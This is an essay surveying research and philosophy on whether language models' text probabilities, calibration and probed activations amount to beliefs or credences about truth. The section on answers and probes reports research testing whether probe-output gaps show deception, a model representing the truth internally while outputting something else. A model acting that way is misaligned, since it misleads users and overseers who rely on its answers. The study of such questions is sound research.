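Small changes in a prompt can switch a model's aim between matching the frequencies of words in text and giving the best answer to a question. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability that matches how often it follows that phrase in text, say 0.7. If the prompt instead presents the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, a good answerer names "are" every time, so the probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise a 2023 paper by Hu and Levy for expecting a perfect model to give the same probabilities in both cases. They argue that the gap Hu and Levy measured is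 not a defect in the models.

A defender of the identity view can require the source to be a witness, or a later witness for future events. The probability that tomorrow's newspaper will report heads, given that it reports the toss at all, is 0.60 if the paper is as likely to report the toss after heads as after tails. This repair seems to work for elections and coin tosses, but it does not help with questions that nobody will ever check, such as whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on a particular day. The right credence is about 0.5, but the text contains no witness, and an actual expert would decline to answer. The defender then has to bring back an imaginary source who knows everything, along with the difficulties that involves.

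### Competing wordings and stated probabilities

Even with the right source, a claim's probability is spread over many strings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.20, "The capital is Paris" 0.10 and "Rome" 0.35. The most probable string is "Rome", although the answers that mean Paris total 0.60. This is surface-form competition, in which different wordings of one answer split its probability. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings, as the Minimal Assent Connection does for assent, works for short answers. Wagner and Abend point out that this is harder for longer answers that describe several events at once.

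Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state its probabilities, which avoids this problem. They admit that the stated numbers are often poorly calibrated, but cite work that found them better than estimates from token probabilities. Stated probabilities are also coarse, and listing them for every possible outcome soon becomes impractical as outputs get longer.

Wagner and Abend mainly argue that these are limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, so ordinary improvements can reduce them. By contrast, a model trained to match text is supposed to reproduce a habit of writing "heads", so removing that habit would mean changing the training data or the loss. Wagner and Abend also suggest that models could produce better numbers by reasoning, for example by building an explicit statistical model of the situation and calculating from it.

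This is a convincing case for how to get useful probabilities, but it does not settle what credence is. When a base model outputs "60%", it is still predicting what some writer would put. Reporting bias affects such numbers too, since people rarely state probabilities for things they take for granted. In a post-trained model, the number could come from an internal estimate of the event or from a prediction of what a good forecaster would say.

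### What text probabilities contain about meaning

Speakers' choices about what to say make it harder to learn what is true, but they can also provide information. Merrill and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor's text probabilities can be used to determine which sentences entail which. One version of the proof assumes that speakers try to be informative and brief, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, and it leads to a test that researchers can apply to real models.

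Let xy stand for a text in which sentence y follows sentence x, and x$ for a text that ends after x. Having said x, a speaker with beliefs w says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

Here I(y | x; w) is the information that y adds for a listener who has already taken in x, c(y) is the cost of saying y, which could be its length, and α is how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. If x entails y, then y adds no information and only its cost matters. The probability of continuing with y, divided by the probability of stopping, is exp(c($) − c(y)), whatever else the speaker believes. Saying y a second time also adds no information, so it gives the same ratio. Therefore, if x entails y,

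p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Suppose that saying y, "John has at least one cat", takes 2 more units of effort than stopping. After x, "John has at least two cats", speakers say y exp(−2), or 0.135, times as often as they stop. They repeat y after itself at the same rate, because it adds no information in either case. If y were about John's dog, it would tell the listener something new after x, and the two ratios would generally differ. The 2022 paper also presented the converse, that x entails y whenever the two ratios are equal, but according to a later erratum, the test can give false positives for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

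The theorem assumes a predictor that has learned the distribution perfectly, which is hard to achieve. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on texts that say the same thing twice. Such texts are so rare that a model can badly misestimate their probabilities with almost no effect on its loss. In an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, even a simple model that uses only short sequences distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance.

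A more general proof does not depend on Grice. It shows that one can in principle recover any relation between the meanings of sentences from an ideal predictor's probabilities, provided that whenever two accounts of meaning disagree about the relation, speakers would produce some text with a different probability under each account. The proof does not give a method for recovering the relation, and there might not be a practical one.

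If these assumptions hold, text probabilities contain information about truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. Merrill and colleagues present this as a reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. The result also matters for credence. Anyone with coherent credences is at least as confident in "John has at least one cat" as in "John has at least two cats", since the second entails the first. Text likelihoods often break this rule, because an entailed sentence can be longer or rarer than the one that entails it, but taken together they contain the information needed to state the rule. The identity view and the separate-variable view can both accept this, but neither gets much support from it. The theorem concerns what someone could calculate from the outputs, and a network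 could produce those outputs without representing truth conditions in any one place.

The test detects entailment in real models, but often in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied it to models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have already implied, so entailed continuations should be relatively improbable. On the broad collections, they were more probable than non-entailed ones. With its sign reversed, the test detected entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better generally did better. On sentences built around "and" and "or", the original version worked better.

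Their explanation is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. Many of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and many others summed up a review or concluded an argument. Allowing for listeners who miss things did not explain the reversal, but allowing for speakers who give reasons before stating a conclusion might. They also note that the models could be misestimating some of the probabilities.

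The reversal makes the theorem less useful as a practical method, but it supports the broader claim that predicting text well involves sensitivity to meaning. Like the banana example, it also shows that inferring a fact about meaning or the world from the probability of a text requires the right account of why people say what they do, and that a plausible account can get even the direction wrong.

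### How often confident answers are right

Despite these difficulties, the probabilities of a base model's answers are often very good measures of confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this in a way that accounts for competing wordings. They gave each model five example questions with answers, followed by a new question, and sampled 50 answers. They then grouped the answers by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", its confidence in Paris is 0.70. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

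More than 650 such evaluations covered models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got many more questions wrong.

The explanation extends the reasoning about loss that Kalai and colleagues applied to individual strings. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of every wording of its leading answer on those questions would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds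 the helpful adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

To test this, they gave Qwen2.5 base models small add-ons, trained to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model was also well calibrated. A calibrated model therefore seems to have a probability over meanings before it settles on any wording, which is much more than text likelihood. But this is the probability that the model will give a particular answer, and the mechanism doesn't require a separate estimate of which answer is correct.

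Calibration fails when the model reasons at length before answering, because it cannot predict where its reasoning will lead. On grade-school mathematics problems, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts reached a different one. The share of attempts that agree therefore partly measures how often the model makes mistakes while reasoning, and it would be odd to call that share its credence in the answer.

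Post-training can do more damage to calibration. On a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.017 when giving only a final answer, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points on average. The post-trained version had an error of 0.947, meaning it was nearly always certain and nearly always wrong. That figure may exaggerate the problem, since Nakkiran and colleagues discarded responses that were too long to be bare answers, and Qwen models often reasoned even when told not to. In a cleaner comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained further to imitate good responses were both better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. In the abstract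 of the ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to instruction tuning generally, but they explain in the paper itself that their theory covers any training that uses cross-entropy loss, including training on example responses.

This pattern partly supports Wagner and Abend. They argue that a model rewarded for good answers should put nearly all its probability on its best guess, and that calling this overconfidence confuses two different targets. But they also expect a question to make even a base model predict best guesses, and the base models here kept their probabilities spread out in proportion to their accuracy. This is probably because people who answer trivia questions in the training text usually know the answers, like the witnesses to the coin toss. The model's uncertainty about what they will say therefore mostly reflects its uncertainty about the facts.

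For the same reason, good calibration on trivia cannot show whether a model tracks the truth or just what knowledgeable people say. The theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text and whose answers are correct about as often as answers in that text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that calibration could fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Suppose that, for each of several such questions, 70% of the relevant text repeats a myth. A model that matched the text would be 70% confident in answers that are all false.

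### When answers and probes disagree

Even if a model's answers are badly calibrated, its activations might contain better information about what is true. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on two very old base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared the answers each model rated most probable with those of a linear probe trained on its activations. The probes were always more accurate. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5%, against 61.8% for the model's answers, on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, 88.6% against 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on a set of true and false claims about everyday facts.

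Liu and colleagues tested some researchers' comparison of such gaps to deception, in which the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. They checked how confident the probe and the model's answer each were when the two disagreed. If the comparison were right, the probe would be confidently correct and the answer confidently wrong in many cases. They found a significant number of these cases only in the set of everyday claims, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was unsure. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe had little confidence either way, so the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. Elsewhere, each method did better on different questions, and averaging their probabilities raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%.

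The comparison favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered a single style of prompt with no examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the everyday claims, but still trailed it by 1.7 on the web questions. They also thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially for the everyday claims.

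Wagner and Abend object that the experiment relies on the assumption that answer probabilities should match the probability of being correct. The objection has less force for base models, which can be well calibrated after five examples. A more likely problem is that a bare question gives a base model very little information about who is answering. GPT-J's 50.4% is at chance level, while the 71.0% from its activations shows that they contained information relevant to the truth of the claims. On the separate-variable view, the activations could have contained an estimate of the facts, but the prompt did not elicit it. A defender of the identity view would say that the activations contained what a better-informed source would answer, but the prompt led the model to answer as a less informed source would.

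## Whether states that serve prediction can be beliefs

According to both explanations, GPT-J's activations contain an estimate, either of the facts or of a source's answer. On the no-belief view, no such estimate is a belief, however accurate. Defenders of this view give quite different reasons, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

### Prediction without judgement

Shanahan (2022) compares three prompts in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A good model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but in each case the model is outputting words that are likely to come next. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word follows "The country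 to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can store knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but people who say that Wikipedia "knew" something are speaking figuratively.

The nursery rhyme shows that a model can predict some text without representing anything except words, but not that it predicts all text this way. Someone who had never seen the sentence about Rwanda could still complete it by remembering a map, and a model might have built up something like a map from other sentences.

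Shanahan also argues that a state counts as a belief about the world only if its holder can revise it in light of evidence from the world. A person who doubts the claim about Burundi can look at an atlas, ask a friend or argue the matter out. A base model cannot check its words against anything, and its training supplied only text.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, build on Bender and Koller's argument that training text supplies only the form of language. They hold that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or the reader. They call it a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together forms it has observed, and they argue that readers supply the meaning. Part of their evidence was that models such as BERT had passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in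 the test data. That evidence tells us little about current models, which are far more capable. In the rest of their argument, they infer what a model contains from what it was trained on.

### Goals and means

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system whose goal is to predict text may still have beliefs, because a goal does not determine how the system achieves it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, distinguishing true statements from false ones could be a good way to predict text. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein add that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things.

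Levinstein and Herrmann concede that this only makes it a serious possibility that language models have beliefs. In some conditions, a system does just as well or better with false beliefs. In some evolutionary models, for example, agents do better when they misperceive the payoffs of a game. In other conditions, a system does best by forming no beliefs and acting the same way whatever happens. They therefore regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

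Working out the truth improves prediction only to the extent that what people write depends on the facts, as the earlier formal model of worlds and sources shows. Take yes-or-no questions on which a predictor's credence is 0.5. If every source is reliable, with an error rate of 5%, working out the truth would reduce the predictor's average loss per answer from 0.69 to 0.20. If, as before, 70% of the sources instead say yes 80% of the time whatever the facts, it would reduce the loss only from 0.60 to 0.56. If all the sources did this, it would not reduce the loss at all. A network with limited capacity might therefore ignore truths that barely improve its predictions.

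The investor example answers Shanahan's claim about base models, that a mere sequence predictor cannot be sensitive to truth, but not his point about evidence from the world. Levinstein and Herrmann also admit that they have not fully dealt with the worry that a model's internal variables are not truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false. For instance, a variable that marks a passage as formal can help prediction without amounting to a claim about anything outside the text. They suggest finding out which latent variables models use and working out what would make one of them truth-apt.

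Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies having meant that language models are just next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He says it applies most naturally when someone finds something out and acts differently as a result, for example by walking over to see whether a pot is full of water. The word fits a base model badly because the model is entirely passive. A chatbot at least does something, and it is natural to talk loosely about what it thinks. The word needs fewer caveats for systems that take images, retrieve web pages or run code, and fewer still for robots.

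Many current assistants can search the web and run code, so on this account the case against belief applies mainly to base models. The case is also about how to use the word "belief", so one could accept it and still hold that a base model contains an estimate of the facts that guides its predictions.

### Truth as a standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a base model's states represent the world, but deny that they are beliefs. They argue that a belief is correct if it is true and defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are a head chef has a defective belief, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen, while someone who only imagines being one makes no mistake. A base model's states have the function of helping to match the training text, and a state that does this is working as it should whether or not it is true.

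The argument applies even to a model that predicts text using a world model. Suppose in nearly all the training text, humans have exactly five senses. A world model in which humans have five senses would be simpler than an accurate one and might predict the text just as well. It would be defective as a set of beliefs but not as part of a text predictor. Hofweber and colleagues accept that true representations will probably help more often than false ones, but hold that truth is then only a means to matching the text.

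The same argument would imply that humans have no beliefs. Natural selection favoured brain states that helped people survive and reproduce, so by this reasoning the standard for human states would be reproductive success rather than truth. One could answer that a part can have its own function. A heart's function is to pump blood, although selection favoured hearts because they helped animals reproduce. But then a base model's state could also have the function of being true, if training preserved it because it was true and its truth reduced the loss. Hofweber and colleagues therefore need another difference between the two cases. They may have one in their observation that people learn from a world without contradictions, while models learn from text that is full of them.

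### How far the exceptions hold

Hofweber and colleagues think that some language models might well have beliefs. When human raters reward truthful answers during further training, the training selects a model's internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. A model connected to a camera can have states that respond to how things are, since the function of perception is to show how things are. A model's states may also acquire the purpose of being true if developers choose the training text because it is true, but it isn't enough for the text to merely happen to be true.

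The exception for human ratings is open to doubt because, as Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out, raters can reward only what they believe. If 80% of raters think that humans have exactly five senses, training will mostly reward saying so. The standard for a state is therefore the raters' approval if it comes from what training actually rewarded. If it comes instead from what the developers were trying to achieve, the standard is truth, but then base models are hard to exclude, because developers often pretrain them in order to build assistants that answer correctly. Hofweber and colleagues leave the question open and note that philosophers face a similar one about whether perception connects people to the world or only to how it appears.

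Shanahan had already argued that such tuning changes little. He invents a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people admire and others despise. A base model given "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or an insult. After raters have rewarded neutrality, it might continue with "a well-known politician". In his view the model is still predicting likely words, but now ones that raters would approve of. Developers could get an equivalent model by adding enough text written by raters to the pretraining data. He concludes that the finished model matters more than the process that produced it.

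For Hofweber and colleagues, the process matters a great deal. If two developers trained identical networks on the same true sentences, one choosing them for their truth and the other for their clear grammar, the networks would have the same parameters, activations and outputs. Yet only the first developer's network would qualify for the exception. This is not absurd, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But no probe could detect the difference, so experiments on activations cannot settle whether a model has beliefs in this sense.

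Du and colleagues found that truth probes trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B worked nearly as well on its instruction-tuned version. If instruction tuning turned the model's states into beliefs, it did so without much changing how those states separate true statements from false ones.

The exception for perception requires more than training on images. Hofweber and colleagues say that a model trained on text and comic-book pictures would not perceive anything just from that training. Shanahan notes that a model might describe an image as showing a dog because the image contains a kennel. He suggests that talk of belief would be less problematic if the model checked its descriptions against the image, perhaps with human help, and training then discouraged the false ones.

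Even a model that qualifies for an exception can be judged by two standards, truth and accurate prediction of text. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing to aim at the truth, or it may be correctly predicting contradictory text. To distinguish these cases, Hofweber and colleagues propose pretraining models on artificial text whose consistency researchers control.

### Information that the system does not use

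Whether or not these states are called beliefs, researchers need to know when something a probe decodes belongs to the model rather than to the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this problem with a forecaster who reverses the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong.

Information theory makes the problem precise. The mutual information between two variables is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

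where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after learning Y. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall, H(X) is 1 bit. A tip from someone who is always wrong removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit, exactly as much as a tip from someone who is always right. A tip from someone who is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits, the same as a tip from someone who is right 80% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels learns whichever reading of the activations makes it accurate, and this need not be how the rest of the network reads them. The uncle buys the stocks that he expects to rise, so it is his purchases, not the forecaster's predictions, that reveal his beliefs.

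Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The forecaster's predictions meet the first condition but not the second, because the uncle never acts on them.

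Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar account but stresses that using a representation need not lead to success. Someone who lines up north on a map of Toronto with south on a compass will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. Similarly, the uncle can represent a stock as about to rise and lose money because of it. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had available, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the walker does depends on that information. Yetman argues that language models have representations in this sense, but stays neutral on whether these concern the world or only features of text. The dispute between the identity view and the separate-variable view is about a narrower version of that question.

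### Criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone.

A decoded state is accurate if it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned. The uncle can be wrong about every stock and still have beliefs, as long as he is right about things like whether there are chairs in the room. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, because someone could train a model on systematically misleading text. They decided against this because reasonableness is much harder to test and explains a model's success less well. Accuracy has the weakness already described for truth probes, since researchers can measure it only on settled questions.

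A state is coherent if it gives consistent answers across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1.

However, the shares of people who accept each claim can also be coherent. If a third of a population accepts only claim A, a third accepts only claim B, and a third accepts both, then two thirds accept A, two thirds accept B, and everyone accepts at least one. These shares obey the rule for combining probabilities, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The same holds whenever each person's opinions are complete and consistent. A state that recorded how many people accept each claim could therefore pass every test of probabilistic coherence.

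Uniformity means that one way of decoding the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth with a different code for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not decode its beliefs about a new subject.

Use means that the state helps to determine the model's output in the way that a belief would. This is easier to test for a representation of grammar than for a belief. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because the output also depends on the model's aim. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform or to deceive, but it says different things in each case. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking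 a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers pushed its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then chose the newspaper, this would suggest that the state guides its reasoning. Such a test would be more informative than having the model label a sentence true or false, because a state that only controlled the choice of label would not affect the advice.

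Together, these criteria rule out many accidental correlates of truth, but not a source-conditional likelihood. An estimate of what an excellent source would say could be accurate and coherent, apply to every subject, and guide the model's advice, such as whether to take an umbrella. On the identity view, a belief-like state would be just this kind of estimate.

### Whether reports of confidence are literal

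Researchers routinely report how confident a model is in a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street ask whether researchers mean this literally, and conclude that they generally do. The reports concern claims such as who directed *Fight Club*, as well as claims about which word comes next, so they are not shorthand for token probabilities. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. Several say that they want models to be honest, and warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if a model's own confidence can differ from its prediction of what a good source would say, which the identity view denies.

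Reports meant literally can still be false. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. Credences might explain how a model finds its way around a simulated space using text commands, but so might statistical patterns in language. Successful truth probes add some support, though a probe could also predict truth if a model's desires happened to be stronger for true claims. And a state could mark claims as true or false without recording any degree of confidence.

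Keeling and Street also doubt that current methods would measure credences if models had them. Besides reading off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", researchers ask models to state their confidence, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. A stated confidence is sampled at random from several the model might have given. Counting averages out this randomness, but the result depends on the sampling method.

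For example, suppose a model gives Fincher a probability of 0.40, Coppola 0.35 and Tarantino 0.25, and each name is one token. Sampling from the whole distribution returns Fincher about 40% of the time. A common alternative, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Tarantino drops out and Fincher's share rises to 0.40 / 0.75, or 53%. With a threshold of 0.3, every answer is Fincher.

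Keeling and Street think sampling from the whole distribution avoids this distortion, but they still see no established reason why credences would show up in the frequencies. The calibration theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives a reason why a base model's frequencies would match its accuracy, but not why they would reflect a credence.

### What each position would accept as truth-tracking

For Shanahan, the clearest sign of belief is a system that finds something out by interacting with the world and changes its behaviour accordingly. Discoveries about a base model's activations might show that it encodes a good deal of knowledge, but they could not substitute for that interaction. Bender and colleagues deny that generated text rests on any model of the world, so discovering one that a language model uses would refute that claim. It would not show communicative intent, which they connect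 with accountability for the truth of what is said.

Hofweber and colleagues' argument implies that a base model could track the truth perfectly and still have no beliefs. When the truth and the training text diverge, a base model makes a mistake if it fails to match the text, while a model tuned for truthfulness makes a mistake if it represents something false. Experiments can show whether a state follows the truth or the text, but not which it ought to follow.

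Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a state as a belief if it did well on all four criteria. Doing well on statements whose truth is not correlated with how often people write them would separate truth from text likelihood. Separating truth from source-conditional likelihood takes a different experiment, in which researchers alter the state and measure how the predictions for several speakers change. In the earlier example, a predictor with a credence of 0.10 expects a yes with probability 0.14 from a reliable source, 0.86 from a liar and 0.80 from a careless source. If all three predictions depend on one estimate of the facts, raising that estimate to 0.90 should raise the prediction for the reliable source to 0.86, lower the one for the liar to 0.14 and leave the one for the careless source at 0.80. If the predictor stores a separate figure for each source, raising the figure for the reliable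 source should not change the prediction for the liar.

A joint change would be good evidence for the shared estimate that the separate-variable view predicts. It would not refute the identity view, because a model could predict the liar's statements by computing what a reliable source would say and negating it. A harder case for the identity view would be one where the model has been given measurements that contradict every textbook. If a state matched the measurements and guided the model's other predictions, while the model still predicted that textbook authors would repeat the error, the state would be tracking something other than what those authors say. The identity view could explain that state only by appealing to a source who had seen the measurements and drawn the right conclusion, whether or not any such person had ever written anything.

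## Models trained on artificial data where the truth is known

In ordinary text, true claims also tend to be common, consistent with one another and endorsed by careful writers, so it is hard to tell which of these properties a model has learned. Researchers can separate these properties by writing the training text themselves. They invent a small world, decide what is true in it, and control how often each falsehood appears and who asserts it. The models are tiny by current standards, but the researchers can calculate how much a latent variable for truth would improve the models' predictions.

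### A world in which falsehoods come in pairs

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. The researchers' toy model isolates this pattern from cues such as writing style.

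Each training text is a sequence x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject has one correct attribute, written g(x). For each text, the program that generates the data draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T is 1, both attributes are correct; otherwise, the program picks both at random from the full list of attributes. A text that begins "the capital of France, Rome" will therefore almost certainly pair "Churchill's nationality" with a random attribute.

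If ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes, a predictor that has memorised every correct attribute can still reduce its loss by inferring the hidden bit T. If it ignores T, it always gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99. Its loss on that attribute is then 0.01 bits when the text is true, but about 15.6 bits when it is false, because the remaining 0.01 is spread over hundreds of alternatives. If it instead infers T by checking the first attribute, its loss is zero on true texts and 9 bits on false ones, where all 512 attributes are equally likely. Inferring T thus reduces the loss by about 6.6 bits on the 1% of texts that are false and 0.01 bits on the rest, or 0.08 bits on average.

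As the number of attributes grows, the average saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Before reading a text, a predictor's uncertainty about whether it is true is 1 bit when half the texts are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all of them are. The predictor gains most from checking when this uncertainty is highest.

### How one layer checks a statement

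A model with a single layer can do this check by addition. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model, each token came to add a particular pattern to the activations that follow it. "The capital of France" adds a component for Paris and subtracts one for itself. "Rome" adds a component for the capital of Italy and subtracts one for itself. The layer averages these contributions. After "the capital of France, Rome", the components for Paris and the capital of Italy remain with a plus sign, and those for Rome and the capital of France remain with a minus sign. After "the capital of France, Paris", all the components cancel, because "Paris" adds the component for the capital of France and subtracts the one for Paris. When all the components have size 1, the resulting vector has a squared length of 4 after the false statement and 0 after the true one.

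The model then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. After a true statement the vector is short, so rescaling magnifies its components, including the one for the correct next attribute. That component ends up smaller after a false statement because the vector is longer. The model therefore assigns a high probability to Churchill's correct nationality after a true opening and a much lower one after a false opening.

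Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect the difference. One component of the vector depends only on the position in the text, so before normalisation it has the same value whether the statement is true or false. In the simplest case, normalisation turns a value of 1 into 0.71 after a true statement and 0.58 after a false one, so a probe can tell them apart from that component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a linear probe can separate true from false statements at the first attribute only if the vector is normalised.

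The model therefore contains two things that could be called a representation of truth. One is the stored attribute, which concerns the world. The other, which a truth probe detects, is the signal that the stored attribute matches the one in the text. This signal helps the predictor only as evidence about T, which describes the text's author rather than the world. T corresponds to the source r in the earlier formal model of worlds and sources.

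### Memorising first, checking later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model in which every parameter could change, with 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At that stage it gave nearly all the probability to the correct second attribute even after a false opening. A linear separation between true and false appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model's confidence after false openings began to fall.

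Raising ρ delayed the separation, but it still emerged at ρ = 0.999, where inferring the bit saves only about 0.01 bits. It did not emerge when every text was true. In that case the model learned to ignore the first subject and attribute, which do not help predict the second attribute. The fully trainable model therefore needed some incentive to develop the separation, though a very small one was enough, at least in a world this simple.

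Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of events in small transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers, trained on English sentences. They took the sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts and altered versions of them, and joined them in pairs that were either both true or both false. But each model learned about a single relation, such as what field people work in, so the experiment doesn't explain why truth probes often transfer from one subject to another.

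In a real model the phases are less distinct. Pythia-6.9B is an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy contexts of four statements, either all true or all false, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a true context above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. At step 3,000 the model completed 24% of the test facts correctly and the probe scored 0.59. Both figures rose gradually and together, reaching 88% and 0.83 at the end of training, at step 143,000. The researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation between true and false contexts. They therefore present their circuit as one possible mechanism.

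Progress during pretraining may not be steady. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether copies of a model saved during pretraining follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompt contained examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths and common misconceptions, so a model that followed what sounds true would do badly. As training went on, the copies switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true. The test measured behaviour on prompts rather than activations, but the result makes it doubtful that large models memorise facts and then settle into checking them.

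### Whether real falsehoods cluster

The co-occurrence hypothesis is also a claim about real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked it on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how factual each reported event was. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If false events were distributed independently, two events from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

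This is weak support, mainly because this style of annotation labels an event false if the article presents it as not having happened. An accurate report that a strike was called off and that no trains were cancelled would therefore contain two "false" events. The numbers show that such events cluster, which is slightly different from showing that inaccurate statements do.

Better evidence comes from how pretrained models behave. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete facts about which languages people speak. The correct completion was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, as expected if the model had learned that false statements appear together. They then added a multiple of the mass-mean direction, which points from false sentences to true ones, to the activations in the eleventh layer. This tended to make the correct completion more probable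 even after false sentences, so the direction affects the model's predictions. The result is consistent with the model tracking how truthful the document is, which is a fact about its author. It does not show how the model determined which sentences were true.

### Truth as the most frequent answer

In the toy world, the true attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training text, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. Even if 90% of the texts were false, each subject would still be followed by its correct attribute about 10% of the time and by any particular wrong one about 0.2% of the time. A small group of writers can therefore determine what the model stores if they agree with each other and the others don't agree among themselves.

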